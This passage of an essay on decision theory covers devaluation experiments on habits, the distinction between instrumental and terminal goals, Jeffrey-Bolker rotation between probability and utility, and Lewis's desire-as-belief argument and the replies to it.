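Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small a share of value is mixed into the reward, as long as the end is valuable and rare enough. The proof covers only their example, though they expect similar trouble wherever ends are rare and the means to them are unpleasant but easy to repeat. The mistake is easy to make when learning from people's choices. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste or she may be looking after her health. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she is looking after her health.

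### What rats do when the reward goes bad

Psychologists have been running experiments like the broken coffee machine case since the early 1980s. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then put some rats off the first food and others off the second by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer delivered food. They pressed less if the injections had followed the food they had worked for than if they had followed the free food. The rats could not have learned this during the test, because pressing had no effect. The most likely explanation is that they combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food, as Rosa would.

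Adams (1982) varied the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after he devalued the food. Rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food he had not devalued, so after enough practice, pressing no longer depended on the value of the food.

This resembles Allport's functional autonomy, but the rats had not necessarily come to value pressing. The usual explanation is that they had formed a habit, in which the sight of the lever triggers the response directly. A rat that wanted to press for its own sake should be willing to learn something new to do it, such as opening a door to reach the lever, whereas a rat with only a habit would press when it found the lever in front of it but would not learn a new way to reach it. Only the first rat's pressing would count as a goal under Ward's requirement that a goal be able to produce the same outcome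 through different behaviours. Devaluation can show that an action is no longer a means to its old end, but we need a further test to find out whether it has become an end.

Researchers have struggled to induce habits in people through long training. One early experiment seemed to succeed, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failures, and other groups could not replicate the early result either. In a second test, responding prevents the reward instead of producing it. A habit should survive this as well, but Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that the test did not detect habits in people (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

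More recently, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reported inducing habits with a game-like mobile app that people used in their daily lives. Those who trained longer became less sensitive to devaluation. But the more engaged users, who received more training and more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed, so repetition alone cannot explain habit formation.

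Experimenters may also mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that this happens when experimenters fail to make an outcome undesirable enough. Someone who keeps responding because she still wants the reward looks just like someone acting out of habit. Even this test of whether an action is a means therefore depends on knowing what the person wants.

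### Whether instrumental goals have a different structure

Devaluation experiments test whether means and ends respond differently to change. In *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the two kinds of goal also differ in what they require. For example, someone whose only goal in life is to bake one chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if she has no cocoa powder and sets out to get some, she does mind breaking the eggs or melting the oven in the process, because she still needs them for the cake. Her goal of getting cocoa therefore comes with unstated constraints against making her other subgoals harder.

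In their second example, a chef cares only about the long-term success of a restaurant, and baking a cake is one of his many tasks. He does not know what customers will order tomorrow, so he avoids wasting ingredients that other dishes might need. Other chefs are working too, so he puts the eggs back where those chefs will look for them. He also leaves clean plates and counter space for everyone, whereas he might take all of them if the cake were his terminal goal.

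Wentworth and Lorell have found a real difference, but it comes partly from giving the baker only one terminal goal. Someone who wants a cake and also wants to keep her kitchen will not melt the oven, even if she values both for their own sake. People usually have many ends, so carefulness about other goals is weak evidence that a goal is instrumental. The standard theory also accounts for the constraints already, since "cocoa and a working oven" is more desirable than "cocoa and a molten oven", and "get cocoa" is just a short name for the part of the plan that still needs doing. The carefulness doesn't extend to everyone either. As Wentworth and Lorell say, the chef might be quite happy to make life difficult for a taxi driver in another city.

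They go on to ask whether a mind needs terminal goals at all. It might instead avoid interfering with subgoals that are useful for almost any purpose, whoever is pursuing them. They propose this as a way to build safer artificial agents that behave predictably and don't obstruct people. It is hard to see how such an agent could do without ends. In reinforcement learning, if every reward is zero, every value is zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, reasons for ends "transmit" to means. An agent without ends would have no such reasons to transmit. If the agent protects useful resources whatever anyone does with them, protecting them is its end, so the proposal is better understood as a suggestion about which terminal goal to choose.

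Richard Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, doubts that motivations divide cleanly into terminal and instrumental ones, and describes how one kind might become the other. An agent systematises its values when it learns to treat them as special cases of a simpler, broader value. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. People who start with ordinary moral intuitions come to care mainly about maximising welfare, and then see honesty or loyalty as good because they promote it. Scientists do something similar when they treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, but they have to fit the data, whereas an agent systematising its values tries to preserve the ones it already has. Ngo calls this aim conservatism, and thinks most people give it more weight against simplicity than utilitarians do.

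If Ngo is right, a value can be terminal at one time and subordinate later without anyone deciding to demote it. Wentworth and Lorell describe how goals fit together at a given moment, so the two accounts are compatible, though they disagree about how tidy the arrangement is likely to be. The baker knows she wants cocoa only for the cake, but someone who has only partly systematised her values may not know whether she still cares about honesty for its own sake. She could consider a lie that would not harm anyone's welfare. If she still objects to it, her new value has not fully absorbed the old one.

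On one psychological theory, morality has five foundations, one of which is concern about harm. Ngo suggests that many Westerners have come to treat the other four as means of preventing harm. Psychologists have asked people about acts that violate those four but hurt nobody, such as consensually eating the dead, and Ngo notes that Westerners are much less likely than other people to condemn them. This fits his account, but a comparison between groups cannot show that anyone's values changed, because the Westerners may never have cared much about the other foundations.

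Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls concretisation. Suppose an artificial agent has learned to value acquiring resources, and its developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn it just as much reward, and if that is the simpler value, it may replace the broader one. The agent would behave the same way throughout this training, and the change would show only when it could acquire something useful that money could not buy.

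## How probability and utility can be exchanged without changing any choice

Wiewiora's two learning programs behaved alike, although one received an extra reward and the other started with optimistic estimates. Similarly, two people who maximise expected utility may make the same choice every time, even if one cares more about an outcome and the other thinks it more likely.

### Changing the stakes instead of the odds

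Suppose a woman has to call a coin toss. Her credence is 1/2 in each outcome. Correctly calling heads is worth 2 to her, correctly calling tails is worth 1, and a wrong call is worth nothing. The expected utility of calling heads is therefore 1, and that of calling tails is 1/2. Her brother thinks the coin is biased. His credence is 2/3 in heads and 1/3 in tails. A correct call is worth 1.5 to him either way, and a wrong call is worth nothing. His expected utilities are the same as hers, 1 for calling heads and 1/2 for calling tails.

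In any table like Savage's, we can multiply the probability of a state by a positive number if we divide every utility in that state by the same number. The product of each probability and utility stays the same, so the expected utilities do too. The only restriction is that the new probabilities must add up to 1. Here is the umbrella decision again, with the credence in rain lowered from 0.6 to 0.5.

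| | Rain (credence 0.5) | No rain (credence 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 6 | dry, encumbered: 4 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, free: 8 | 4 |

The last column has not changed, but staying dry with an umbrella is now worth 6 in the rain and 4 otherwise. Savage rules this out by requiring an outcome to be worth the same in every state. That leaves open which outcomes are worth the same in every state. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting a dollar if the government falls and getting a dollar if it survives. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her credence that it will fall is 1/2. But suppose a dollar will buy 200 yen if the government falls and 100 yen if it survives. Then she is also indifferent between getting 200 yen if it falls and getting 100 yen if it survives. If a yen is worth the same to her either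 way, her credence that it will fall is 1/3.

Financial traders make this exchange on purpose. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and an investor values an extra pound twice as much in a slump, when she would be poorer. A share will be worth £120 in a boom and £60 in a slump, an average of £90. Ignoring interest, she will pay only £80 for it, because the pounds it brings in a boom matter less to her. Someone who valued every pound equally but gave the slump a probability of 2/3 would also pay £80. Traders call 2/3 for the slump and 1/3 for the boom the *risk-neutral probabilities*, and use them to price contracts whose payoff depends on the share. If the market offers no riskless profits and people can insure against every outcome, exactly one set of these probabilities fits its prices. Traders move the extra value the investor places on money in a slump into the probabilities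 because it makes the arithmetic easier, not because they believe a slump has a 2/3 chance.

To leave every choice unchanged, the exchange must rescale the utility of every outcome in each state whose probability changes. Suppose a founder cares only about expected profit, and her company has a one-in-ten chance of earning $9 billion. She might find it more encouraging to imagine that success is 90% likely and would bring in $1 billion. But this lowers her credence in failure from 90% to 10%, so she must count every dollar she would have after a failure as nine dollars. If she forgets, she will save too little.

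Rescaling preserves every choice between acts, but it can change what someone would be glad to hear. With a credence of 0.8 that she will take the umbrella, the original walker hopes for a dry day, since V(no rain) is 6 and V(rain) is 4. With the rescaled numbers, both values are 4.8 and she does not care whether it rains. These are different preferences in Jeffrey's theory, which allows another exchange of probability and utility that preserves every preference.

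### Nesov's ratio and Garrabrant's arrows

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov rewrote Jeffrey's formula in a way that makes this exchange easy to see. Suppose that a proposition A covers finitely many possibilities x, each with a probability p(x) and a utility u(x). The desirability of A is its average utility:

V(A) = Σ p(x)u(x) / Σ p(x)

The denominator is P(A). If we call the numerator Q(A), then

V(A) = Q(A) / P(A), and so Q(A) = P(A) × V(A)

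Nesov called Q "shouldness". Broome, who uses the same quantity, regards it as just a convenient construction.

Adding a constant to every utility changes no preference, so we can make all the utilities positive and then scale them so that their overall average is 1. Q is then never negative and adds up to 1, so it obeys the laws of probability, as P does. When the agent learns something, we can update P and Q by the same rule, and the ratio Q/P still ranks her options correctly. We could also swap them, calling Q her probability function and −P/Q her utility function. Whenever Q/P is higher for one proposition than for another, −P/Q is too, so her preferences stay the same.

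Scott Garrabrant turned this into a picture, which Abram Demski later published. Each proposition is an arrow that reaches P(A) to the right and Q(A) upwards, so its slope is V(A). For the walker, taking the umbrella is the arrow (0.8, 4), with a slope of 5, and leaving it is (0.2, 0.8), with a slope of 4. If two propositions cannot both be true, we get the arrow for "A or B" by adding their arrows. Here the sum is (1, 4.8), and its slope of 4.8 is the desirability of the walk before she has decided. (Demski suggests that adding arrows might also be a way to merge the preferences of two agents.)

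The agent prefers whichever arrow is steeper. Stretching the picture vertically changes the unit of utility, and adding a multiple of P to Q adds a constant to every utility. Both changes are familiar from the standard theory, and neither affects which arrow is steeper. Rotating the whole picture about its origin doesn't affect this either, as long as no arrow goes past the vertical, where its probability would be negative. This *Jeffrey-Bolker rotation* turns part of what counted as value into probability, and part of what counted as probability into value.

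### How much freedom there is

Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, stated exactly which pairs of functions fit the same preferences. If P and V fit, then P′ and V′ fit as well if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

The numbers must meet three conditions. The determinant ad − bc must be positive, and so must cV(A) + d for every proposition A. For a proposition that is certain to be true, cV + d must equal 1, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. We can see why the ranking survives by subtracting one new desirability from another:

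V′(A) − V′(B) = (ad − bc)(V(A) − V(B)) / [(cV(A) + d)(cV(B) + d)]

Everything on the right except V(A) − V(B) is positive, so A ranks above B after the change exactly when it did before. If c is zero, the probabilities stay the same and only the unit and zero point of utility change.

For example, we can give the walker the new functions P′ = P × (12 − V)/7.2 and V′ = 7V/(12 − V).

| | Original walker | Superstitious walker |
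|---|---|---|
| Utility of getting wet | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of staying dry, encumbered | 5 | 5 |
| Utility of staying dry, hands free | 10 | 35 |
| Credence in rain if she takes the umbrella | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Credence in rain if she leaves it | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Desirability of taking it | 5 | 5 |
| Desirability of leaving it | 4 | 3.5 |

The superstitious walker would love to have her hands free, but thinks it usually rains when she leaves her umbrella at home. All her preferences match the original walker's, so both take the umbrella and hope for a dry day. Unlike in the rescaled table, each outcome is worth the same whatever the weather. But she now believes the weather depends on her choice, at least in the sense that her choice is evidence about it.

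Some of her credences could not have changed. The formula for P′ multiplies the probabilities of equally desirable propositions by the same number, so it preserves their ratio. A dry, encumbered walk is worth 5 with or without rain, so her credence in rain if she takes the umbrella is still 0.6. One of Bolker's axioms, impartiality, relies on the same fact. To test whether two equally desirable propositions A and B are equally probable, we pick a better or worse proposition C that is incompatible with both, and ask whether "A or C" is as desirable as "B or C". The axiom requires the answer to be the same whichever C we pick. If a proposition is neither good nor bad news, its probability cannot change. Someone who doesn't care how a coin lands, and has a credence of 1/2 in heads, will still have that credence after any rotation.

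Nesov pointed out that preferences also restrict the probabilities of propositions that are not equally desirable. Suppose an employee would most like a promotion, then a pay rise, and would least like to be sacked. If she would rather hear "a pay rise or the sack" than "a promotion or the sack", she must think a promotion less likely than a pay rise, since otherwise she would prefer the second. The promotion remains less likely than the pay rise however we rotate her probabilities and utilities.

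### Demski's fork in the road

Demski's example shows how the rotation changes someone's beliefs about her acts. A traveller comes to a fork and does not know which of two worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (worth 1) and the right path to badlands full of bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). She thinks the two worlds are equally likely and gives each path a credence of 1/2 in either world, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. Going left has a desirability of (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25, and going right has a desirability of −0.25.

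Rotating the arrows anticlockwise by 30 degrees gives

P′ = P cos 30° − Q sin 30°

Q′ = P sin 30° + Q cos 30°

The golden city's arrow moves from (0.25, 0.25) to about (0.092, 0.342), so its slope rises from 1 to 3.73. The four new probabilities add up to 0.866, so dividing both coordinates of every arrow by 0.866 makes the probabilities add up to 1 without changing any slope.

| | Probability before | Desirability before | Probability after | Desirability after |
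|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, go left (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Left World, go right (badlands) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right World, go left (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right World, go right (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

Going left still has the higher expected utility, about 0.97 compared with 0.29 for going right. But the traveller's credence that she is in Left World is now about 0.25 if she goes left and 0.69 if she goes right, so she expects whichever path she takes to be the wrong one. She goes left anyway because more is at stake in Left World. The difference in utility between the paths there has grown from 2 to 4, while in Right World it has grown only from 1 to about 1.45.

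The rotation leaves her overall credence in Left World at 1/2, because learning that she is there would be neither good nor bad news for her. It changes only how the worlds are correlated with her choice. The rotation must be less than 45 degrees in either direction. The arrow for the golden city starts at 45 degrees and the arrow for the badlands at −45 degrees, so a 45-degree turn would make one of them vertical.

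### Optimism and contentment

An exchange like this is also possible in a theory that keeps outcomes, which Bolker's does not. Samet and Schmeidler (2022), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, keep Savage's states and outcomes but consider someone who has already acted. For example, Eve has sent a paper to a journal and cares only about whether the journal rejects it, asks for a revision or accepts it. She has preferences about other events, such as Alice being the editor who handles it, only because they make some outcomes more likely than others. Once she knows that the journal has accepted the paper, she does not care who handled it. Samet and Schmeidler use this indifference to identify outcomes from her preferences. Roughly, an outcome is the broadest event that further information cannot make better or worse.

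One description of Eve gives rejection, revision and acceptance of her paper probabilities of 1/3 each and utilities of 0, 1/2 and 1. Another gives the same outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1. In both, she is indifferent between learning that she has to revise the paper and learning only that the journal has made a final decision to accept or reject it. On the first description, a final decision is equally likely to be an acceptance or a rejection, so it is worth 1/2, the same as a revision. On the second, it has a 3/4 chance of being an acceptance, so it is worth 3/4, which is again the same as a revision.

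In Samet and Schmeidler's terms, the second Eve is more *optimistic* than the first, because she gives relatively more probability to the better of any two outcomes. She is also more *content*, meaning that she gains relatively less from moving between good outcomes than between bad ones. Moving from rejection to revision gains her 3/4 and from revision to acceptance only 1/4, whereas the first Eve gains 1/2 each time. Samet and Schmeidler prove that these differences always offset each other.

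All the descriptions that fit Eve's preferences can be arranged on a single line from least to most optimistic. Along it, her credence in acceptance rises from just above 0 to just below 2/3, while her credence in a revision stays at 1/3 because a revision is exactly as good as her overall prospects. One further fact about her beliefs, such as her credence in acceptance, would therefore fix all her probabilities, and these would fix her utilities apart from their zero and unit.

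### What rules the exchange out

Savage's tables cannot represent the superstitious walker, because they require rain to have the same probability whatever she does, and her credence in rain is 0.6 if she takes the umbrella and 0.9 if she leaves it. In a draft of their paper, Samet and Schmeidler (2019) prove a related result. If Eve has preferences about events for every possible assignment of outcomes to states, and those preferences fit together in certain ways, only one probability function matches them all, and her utilities are fixed apart from their zero and unit. The rotation multiplies the probability of a state by a number that depends on how good the outcome is in that state. If two acts had different outcomes in the same state, the number would have to be different for each act, so no single probability would suit both.

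Demski thinks that axioms like Savage's exclude the rotation by fiat. These axioms require the agent to rank even acts that she knows to be impossible. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, object to this requirement because an agent is part of the physical world. They argue that a theory should let her consider any proposition she can entertain, including propositions about herself, without making her consider things she takes to be impossible. They think Jeffrey's theory does this better than Savage's.

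This is a reason to doubt Savage's method of measuring beliefs, but it doesn't show that the walker has no definite beliefs about the weather. Most people think that leaving an umbrella at home doesn't affect whether it rains and isn't evidence that it will. Someone who thinks so is not superstitious, even if we can't establish this from her preferences. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce starts from both the agent's preferences and her judgements about what is more likely, and proves that together they fix her probabilities.

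The claim that no choice changes also depends on how the agent chooses. Under causal decision theory, she should consider only what her act would cause, not what it is evidence for. The superstitious walker's overall credence in rain is 2/3. If she thinks her umbrella has no influence on the weather, leaving it at home is worth 1/3 × 35, or about 11.7, and taking it is worth only 5. She should leave it, whereas the original walker should take hers under both causal and evidential decision theory. Their choices would match again if the superstitious walker thought that leaving her umbrella would cause rain, but that is a much stranger belief than thinking it a bad sign.

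Even in Jeffrey's theory, the rotation is impossible if the agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. The superstitious walker's probabilities contain the factor 12 − V, so if anything were worth more than 12 to the original walker, its new probability would be negative. A negative c closer to zero raises this upper limit but doesn't remove it, and a positive c imposes a lower limit instead. If utilities are unlimited in both directions, c has to be zero, and the probabilities are fixed.

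The exchange is possible if utility has a limit in even one direction. If someone values money M in proportion to its amount, without limit, and can't lose any, her utility has a lower limit but no upper one. She has the same preferences as a second person whose utility is M/(1 + M), which never reaches 1, and whose probabilities are proportional to P × (1 + M), where P is the first person's probability. The second person gets less and less from each extra pound but thinks large winnings more likely. Broome concludes that someone can have unlimited utilities without finding anything extremely desirable. He adds that it is unclear what makes preferences unlimited in both directions. Such preferences must have no best and no worst proposition, but this is also true of some preferences that allow the exchange.

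This way of fixing probabilities does not work in Savage's theory, because the theory does not allow unlimited utilities. If it did, one could construct a gamble with a 1/2 chance of a prize worth 2, a 1/4 chance of one worth 4, and so on, which would have infinite expected utility. Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem because it does not let the theorist attach prizes to whatever probabilities she likes.

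### Whether it is only a trick of notation

Some critics think the rotation shows very little. They argue that we can describe any ranking with many different sets of numbers and write any number as a ratio, so calling the denominator "probability" does not make it a probability.

This objection is weak because very few sets of numbers will work. The probabilities have to add up, and the desirability of "A or B" has to be the average of the desirabilities of A and B, weighted by those probabilities. Cubing every desirability would preserve the ranking, but Bolker's theorem implies that no probabilities could then give the required averages. The superstitious walker's credences meet every formal requirement that the original walker's do.

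Another critic argued that probability and utility still differ in the picture of arrows, because all the arrows must lie on one side of some line through the origin, and probability is the distance from that line. Demski replied that there is usually more than one such line. Both points are correct. Probability must be positive in every description and utility need not be, so the two have different roles. But preferences alone do not determine how much of an agent's behaviour to attribute to each.

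Nesov went further in 2009, inferring that choosing a prior (the probabilities a person starts with before seeing any evidence) is part of working out what that person values, and that if human values are complicated, there can be no simple answer to what the prior should be. He has since written that probability and utility are both aspects of preference, and that neither is more objective than the other.

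The rotation supports this only if we already take preferences to be basic, as in the view Easwaran calls orthodox. On the view he calls naive, the walker's credence in rain comes first and helps explain what she prefers. Different sets of credences could have produced the same preferences, just as different pairs of numbers can have the same sum, but that doesn't make her credence part of her preferences. Jaynes would also choose a prior based on what she knows, without considering what she wants.

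Nesov limits the claim to cases where we start from a complete decision procedure. He says we are then not free to adopt probabilities that conflict with that procedure. If we start instead with a world and only a vague idea of how to act in it, he allows that probability would be much more independent of preference. People usually start this way when deciding whether to take an umbrella, since they look at the forecast before they decide.

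## Whether desiring something is believing it good

The original walker and the superstitious one have the same preferences, but these come from different combinations of belief and value. A more ambitious proposal would eliminate value as a separate component. If wanting something is simply believing that it would be good, then a complete list of a rational person's credences already covers everything she wants.

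David Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988) begins with a case that seems to support this. A philosophy department must choose between two job candidates. Neiss is an old friend, sensible and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. A professor reluctantly votes for Meane because she believes that hiring him would be good, all things considered. Her belief seems to have moved her against her desire. Lewis replies that desires can be warm or cold. She has a warm desire to have Neiss as a colleague, but she also has a cold desire to hire the best candidate, and Humeans never claimed that only warm desires move us.

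An anti-Humean can accept that the professor has a cold desire and still ask where it came from. If a rational person must want whatever she believes would be good, then the belief is enough to motivate her. The claim is limited to rational people because others often fail to want what they think good. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, point out that even a Humean such as Michael Smith could accept this limited claim. The anti-Humean usually adds that the belief itself motivates in the way a desire is supposed to. Lewis set out to prove that even a rational person can't keep her desires matched to her beliefs about what is good, which would undermine both claims.

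### Lewis's argument

Lewis expressed the proposal as an equation, the *desire-as-belief thesis*. For every proposition A there is a proposition A° (pronounced "A halo"), that A is good, and every rational agent satisfies

V(A) = C(A°)

Here C is her credence and V is desirability as Jeffrey defined it. If the professor is 80% confident that it would be good for Meane to get the job, his getting it has a desirability of 0.8. Lewis ignored degrees of goodness for simplicity. We also have to scale V to run from 0 to 1, because credences lie in that range. Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the same agent has other, equally good pairs of credence and value functions for which the equation fails. For instance, a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation can make the equation fail without changing any preference, so nobody could establish the thesis from an agent's preferences alone.

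Lewis's original proof was complicated, and *Desire as belief II* (1996) contains a shorter one. Let V(A|A) be the desirability that A has for the agent once she has learned that A is true. Then:

1. The thesis holds now, so V(A) = C(A°).
2. It still holds after she learns A, so V(A|A) = C(A°|A).
3. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is, so V(A|A) = V(A).
4. Therefore C(A°|A) = C(A°).

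The third step is the *invariance* condition, which holds because the weights in Jeffrey's formula are credences given A. They already assume A, so learning A does not change them.

The fourth line means that A and A° are independent. If the professor found out that the department had hired Meane, she would learn nothing about whether hiring him was good. That could be true of her today, but ordinary learning destroys this independence. Suppose she gives a probability of 1/4 to each of the four combinations of whether Meane gets the job and whether it would be good if he did. Then a reliable colleague tells her that the department will have made a mistake if it turns Meane down. This means that either he gets the job or it would have been good if he had, which is "A or A°".

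| | Before | After learning "A or A°" |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He doesn't get it, and it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He doesn't get it, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |
| C(A°) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C(A°\|A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The thesis implies that V(A), the desirability of hiring Meane, should now be 2/3. But the colleague ruled out only a case in which Meane doesn't get the job. The cases in which he does are as likely as before relative to each other, so their average desirability, and therefore V(A), should still be 1/2.

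We can't avoid this by asking only for a rough match. If the professor had given Meane a 1 in 100 chance of getting the job, the colleague's remark would have raised her credence in A° from 0.5 to 0.99, with V(A) still at 0.5. Lewis concluded that we have to give up either the thesis or the standard rule for updating credences, and he thought the rule was much safer. Horacio Arló Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi reached another negative result, which they put in the title of their paper, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*.

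### Blocking the argument

Stefánsson and Bradley reject the Invariance premise. Jeffrey set the desirability of a tautology at zero, since a tautology is never news. Suppose a woman is 99% sure that she will survive the day, and surviving is worth 1 more to her than dying. On Jeffrey's scale, the desirability of surviving is 0.01 and that of dying is −0.99. If she becomes certain that she will survive, the desirability of surviving drops to 0. In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates similarly claims that nobody desires what he already has.

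But only the zero point has moved. Surviving is still worth 1 more than dying, and Stefánsson and Bradley agree that the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Under the desire-as-belief thesis, however, the zero is not arbitrary, because the thesis sets desirability equal to a credence. Suppose desirability runs from 0 to 1 and the tautology always has a desirability of 1/2. Then a mother who is certain that her son survived an operation must have a credence of exactly 1/2 that this was good. If she is certain she has a flat tyre, she must have the same credence that this is good. Stefánsson and Bradley avoid this result by letting the content of "this is good" change as the agent learns, so rejecting invariance is not enough by itself.

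Lewis defended invariance by arguing that if it fails at all, it must fail for some completely specific possibility. But such a possibility includes a hypothesis about what is good, and we only have to judge the possibility by that hypothesis. Lewis imagined that pain is the sole good and that we are all about to be in everlasting agony. He said he would have to call this possibility good, however little credence he gave it. Stefánsson and Bradley object that a possibility specific enough for this argument would have to include a claim about its own goodness. Self-referential propositions cause trouble elsewhere in philosophy, and someone can believe it would be good if it rained tomorrow without accepting them.

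One can also keep invariance and restrict what the agent can learn. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, divide each possible world into a factual part and an evaluative part, and suppose that the agent's credences about the two are independent. If A is purely factual and A° purely evaluative, they remain independent whatever facts she learns, so the thesis and invariance can both hold. "A or A°" mixes fact and value, so Bradley and List do not allow it as evidence in this model.

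This consistency has a serious drawback. If the professor discovers that Meane plagiarised his dissertation, she should become less confident that hiring him would be good, but she couldn't if "hiring Meane would be good" were purely evaluative. Bradley and List accept that the thesis may fail for some propositions, and think it least objectionable for complete descriptions of the facts. These already specify whether Meane plagiarised, so the discovery doesn't affect how good any of them is. But people rarely want a complete description of the facts to be true; they usually want something less detailed, such as for Meane to get the job.

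Bradley and List think that invariance loses its appeal when facts and values are correlated. A decathlete who is good at the high jump but slow over 100 metres will hope that the scoring favours jumpers. If she learns that she is going to run fast, she may hope that it favours runners instead. This shows that learning one thing can change how much we want another, but not that learning something can change how much we want that same thing. In a world where her results and the scoring are both settled, her score is the same whatever she believes.

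Williams (2010) raises a related doubt about Lewis's argument in *Counterfactual desire as belief*. Someone who updates correctly on what she learns may still be unable to learn certain propositions on their own. Perhaps nobody can learn a plain fact while leaving all her opinions about what is good unchanged. But the colleague's remark about Meane is hard to rule out this way, because people give each other such advice all the time.

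### Desire in causal decision theory

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that Lewis used the wrong measure of desire. In causal decision theory, which counts only what an act would cause, learning that you will perform the act can change its value. If one of the twins who think alike considers her sister equally likely to be nice or nasty, being nasty has a causal value of 4, the average of 7 (if her sister is nice) and 1 (if her sister is nasty). Once she learns that she will be nasty, she infers that her sister will be too, and the value falls to about 1. This violates invariance, so Lewis's third step fails.

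Lewis was himself a causal decision theorist, but he used the theory only to say which acts to choose, and kept Jeffrey's measure of how desirable something is. A twin could then rationally hope to find that she had been nice and still choose to be nasty. Byrne and Hájek find it strange to separate desire from choice like this. They suggest that the anti-Humean could also reply that Lewis's proof applies only to impossibly idealised agents, or that decision theory can't express what anti-Humeans believe.

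Williams answers the causal proposal by changing the second step of Lewis's argument so that the agent supposes that A were brought about, instead of learning A. Supposing it twice is no different from supposing it once, so the causal value of A is the same within the supposition as outside it. If the thesis holds both within and outside the supposition, her credence in A° must also be the same in both. On one standard version of the theory, supposing A and learning A lead to the same credences for an agent who is certain how everything she cares about depends on what she does. For her, A and A° must therefore be independent again, and learning "A or A°" again makes them dependent.

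One version of causal decision theory avoids the problem. It evaluates an act by the probability of counterfactuals such as "if I did A, things would go well", and A° can then be a counterfactual of this kind. But Williams thinks this version gives unacceptable advice. Suppose the devil offers you two sweets to toss a fair coin a great many times, but you go to hell if it lands heads every time. If you decline, you get one sweet. On some theories of counterfactuals, you can be certain that the coin wouldn't land heads every time if you tossed it. Hell then gets no weight in this version of the theory, so you should play. On a theory that used the chances instead, you shouldn't risk hell for a second sweet.

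Williams objects to particular theories of counterfactuals, but he expects similar trouble wherever the probability of a counterfactual differs from the corresponding chance. Anyone who wants to save the thesis this way must also accept an odd theory of choice.

### What "A is good" could mean

All these replies treat A° as a proposition like any other, which the agent can believe or doubt separately from A. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that the thesis itself rules this out and that Lewis's argument is therefore unsound. Let H be the proposition that something good happens. Trivially, it would be good if something good happened, so by the thesis V(H) = 1 and V(not-H) = 0. The desirability of a tautology is an average over H and not-H, which comes to C(H). It is also an average over A and not-A. When the agent learns A, the first average becomes C(H|A)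 and, given invariance, the second becomes V(A). Hence V(A) = C(H|A), and by the thesis C(A°) = C(H|A).

If Campbell is right, the table of four cases misrepresents the professor's beliefs. Her credence in A° is a credence about what happens if A is true, so learning A can't change it. A and A° therefore stay independent whatever else she learns.

Campbell acknowledges that this exposes the thesis to another of Lewis's arguments, from 1976. Suppose C(A°) always equals C(H|A), and that A could be true whether or not H is. If the professor learned H, her credence in A° would have to become 1, and if she learned not-H, it would have to become 0. Her present credence in A° must be the average of these two values, weighted by her credences in H and not-H, which is C(H). By the supposition it is also C(H|A), so A makes no difference to the probability of H. The same goes for any other proposition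 that could be true whether or not H is. So all these propositions would be equally desirable, and the professor would not care whether Meane gets the job.

Campbell replies that this is not the argument Lewis used against the thesis, and that philosophers still dispute Lewis's earlier results. Both points are fair, but they don't help the thesis much, because the new argument relies on little more than the usual rule for updating and the assumption that A° is an ordinary proposition. Philosophers often resist such arguments about conditionals by denying that conditionals are propositions. If an anti-Humean denies that A° is a proposition, then thinking something good is not an ordinary belief, and the thesis is much less interesting.

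Hájek and Pettit keep A° as a proposition but let it vary with the agent's state of mind. "A is good" would then be like "I am hungry", which is about whoever says it. Lewis's proof assumes that A° is the same before and after the professor hears from her colleague. If the proposition changes, her credence in the new one may match A's new desirability.

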